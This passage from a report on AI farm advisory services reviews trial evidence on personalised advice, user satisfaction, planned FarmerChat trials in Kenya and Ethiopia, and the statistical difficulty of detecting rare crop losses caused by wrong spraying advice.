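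An AI advisor may not match these results even if its answers are as good. Only 4% of farmers with Ama Krushi asked it a question in the first season, so nearly all the benefit came from advice they hadn't requested. Most AI advisors give advice only when asked. A farmer who doesn't know that flood-tolerant rice exists won't ask about it, so AI services should probably send seasonal messages as well.

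### Does personal advice work better?

Developers often argue that AI can tailor advice to each farm. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024), from the agricultural research institute IFPRI, tested whether tailoring helps. The trial covered 100 villages in the Indian state of Haryana and 157 in Kenya over three seasons. In half the villages, agronomists looked at photos of each farmer's crop and sent advice about every two weeks. Farmers in the other villages got generic messages for that stage of the season, at the same intervals.

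Personal advice did no better. Farmers who got it scored no higher on a knowledge test, adopted no more of the recommended practices and reported just as much crop damage. Their yields were 2% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no more likely to say the advice suited their crop.

This is partly because many of the farmers got little personal advice. In India, only 10% to 27% of invited farmers enrolled, depending on the crop and season. Almost half the personalised messages there contained no advice, often because the crop looked healthy, and only about 2% dealt with a problem in the photo. In Kenya, 61% of personalised messages did, yet farmers showed no measurable gain in knowledge and adopted no more practices. The Kenyan yield estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of up to about 12%.

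Agronomists wrote this advice, so an AI advisor that comments on photos has no obvious reason to do better. But it can answer when the farmer has a problem instead of every two weeks. Tailoring advice may also matter more for safety than for average yields, because a farmer's crop determines which weedkillers she can safely use.

### What users of AI advisors report

60 Decibels also surveyed more than 800 users of the five AIEP services, 38% of them women. Collis and colleagues report that the services had an average net promoter score of 60, compared with averages for digital farming services of 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. The score is the percentage of users who rate their likelihood of recommending a service at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or less. Women gave higher scores than men.

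Most complaints were about incomplete or irrelevant answers. One in three users found some of the information hard to understand. That share would probably be larger among typical smallholders, since about 30% of the users had a university degree or similar.

High satisfaction is weak evidence of better harvests. In the text message trials, farmers reported using more lime than the purchase records suggested. In one trial, the farmers whose reports didn't match the records were more likely to name shops that hadn't stocked lime at the time. So when 96% of FarmerChat users in Kenya say that it has improved their farming, some may just be saying so to be polite. The World Bank's report that iSDA's Virtual Agronomist raised yields 1.6 times and profits up to 4.7 times also calls for caution, because it doesn't say what the farmers were compared with and the gains are far above the 4% that Ama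 Krushi achieved.

Even perfect advice is little use to farmers who lack supplies or money. Half of the AIEP users who hadn't acted on the advice said they lacked one or the other. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in Kenya that tries to make supplies easier to find. Its WhatsApp chatbot answers farmers' questions and sends local suppliers summaries of how farmers use it, so that suppliers can see what farmers need. The pilot runs until January 2027. The full trial will include a group that gets only the advice, which should show how much of any gain comes from the link with suppliers.

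### The FarmerChat trials

Two randomised trials are testing FarmerChat, and neither has published results. The Kenyan trial, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, covers 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County. Researchers install the app in 150 villages, show farmers a video of a local farmer meant to raise their ambitions in another 150, do both in 150, and do neither in the remaining 150. An April 2026 update in the AEA RCT Registry added two tests within the 300 villages that get the app. In 100 of them, Digital Green introduces more villagers to the app, and in another 100, users meet to share their experiences.

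The Ethiopian trial covers 317 villages and about 2,600 farming households in Oromia, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026). In a third of the villages, extension officers learn to use FarmerChat. In another third, they also help farmers start using it themselves. The remaining villages get neither. Comparing these groups can show whether an AI advisor does more good when officers use it, since they might notice a wrong answer, or when farmers use it themselves. The trial runs until January 2028.

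The Ethiopian trial can reliably detect only changes in farm revenue of at least 21%. If FarmerChat raised revenue by 4%, the same percentage by which Ama Krushi raised harvests, the trial would probably find no significant effect. It has a better chance of detecting changes in behaviour, such as a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the share of farmers using fertiliser. So finding no clear effect on revenue won't show that the advice was useless.

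### Average gains and rare disasters

A good average result can also hide large losses for a few farmers. In an invented example, 995 of every 1,000 farmers who use an AI advisor gain $20 in a season, while the other five follow a wrong spraying recommendation and lose a $600 crop. The gains total $19,900 and the losses $3,000, so farmers are $16.90 better off on average, and a trial would correctly show a benefit.

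The trial would probably miss the five farmers. In a trial the size of the Kenyan one, about 1,500 farmers would have the app, and seven or eight of them would lose their crop because of it. If 21% of farmers had a severe loss for other reasons, as in Odisha, that would be about 315 farmers in each group, and the two groups could easily differ by 20 by chance. To detect the extra losses reliably, the researchers would need more than 100,000 farmers in each group.

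Researchers could detect harm with far fewer farmers if they asked why each crop failed. For example, if the AI advisor raised the share of farmers who lose a crop right after spraying from one in 1,000 to six in 1,000, about 2,200 farmers in each group would be enough to detect the increase. The service keeps the advice it gives, so researchers could also read what each farmer who lost a crop this way had received. Even if none of 1,500 users had lost a crop this way, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or 3,200 of FarmerChat's 1.6 million users.

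Standard statistical methods can make rare losses even harder to see. Farm profits vary so much that a few extreme values can distort an average, so Cole and colleagues replaced the highest and lowest 2.5% of profits with the values at those cut-offs. This is a sensible way to estimate a typical gain, but it shrinks the rare losses that matter here. Even with this adjustment, they calculated that they would have needed about ten times as many farmers to measure profits precisely.

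A trial also covers only the pests and weather that occur while it runs, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results come out.

These losses have to be compared with those farmers would have without the AI advisor. Some dealers recommend eight times the right dose, so farmers who rely on them presumably ruin crops sometimes too. Ama Krushi prevented about 20 severe losses per 1,000 farmers in a season. An AI advisor that prevented as many and caused five would leave 15 fewer families per 1,000 with a ruined crop. But agronomists wrote Ama Krushi's advice, and no trial has yet shown that an AI advisor can match it.

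The families who lose a crop also aren't the ones who gain, and nobody compensates them. In the invented example, the gains are 6.6 times the losses, so the advice is worth having unless a dollar lost by a ruined family matters more than 6.6 times as much as a dollar gained by the others. A lost dollar might matter that much if the family has to sell its land.

Checking the riskiest answers could make the case for the advisor much stronger. If a pesticide check prevented four of the five disasters, the gains would be 33 times the losses. But the average gain would rise only from $16.90 to $19.38, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect, so a careful service and a careless one could get the same result.
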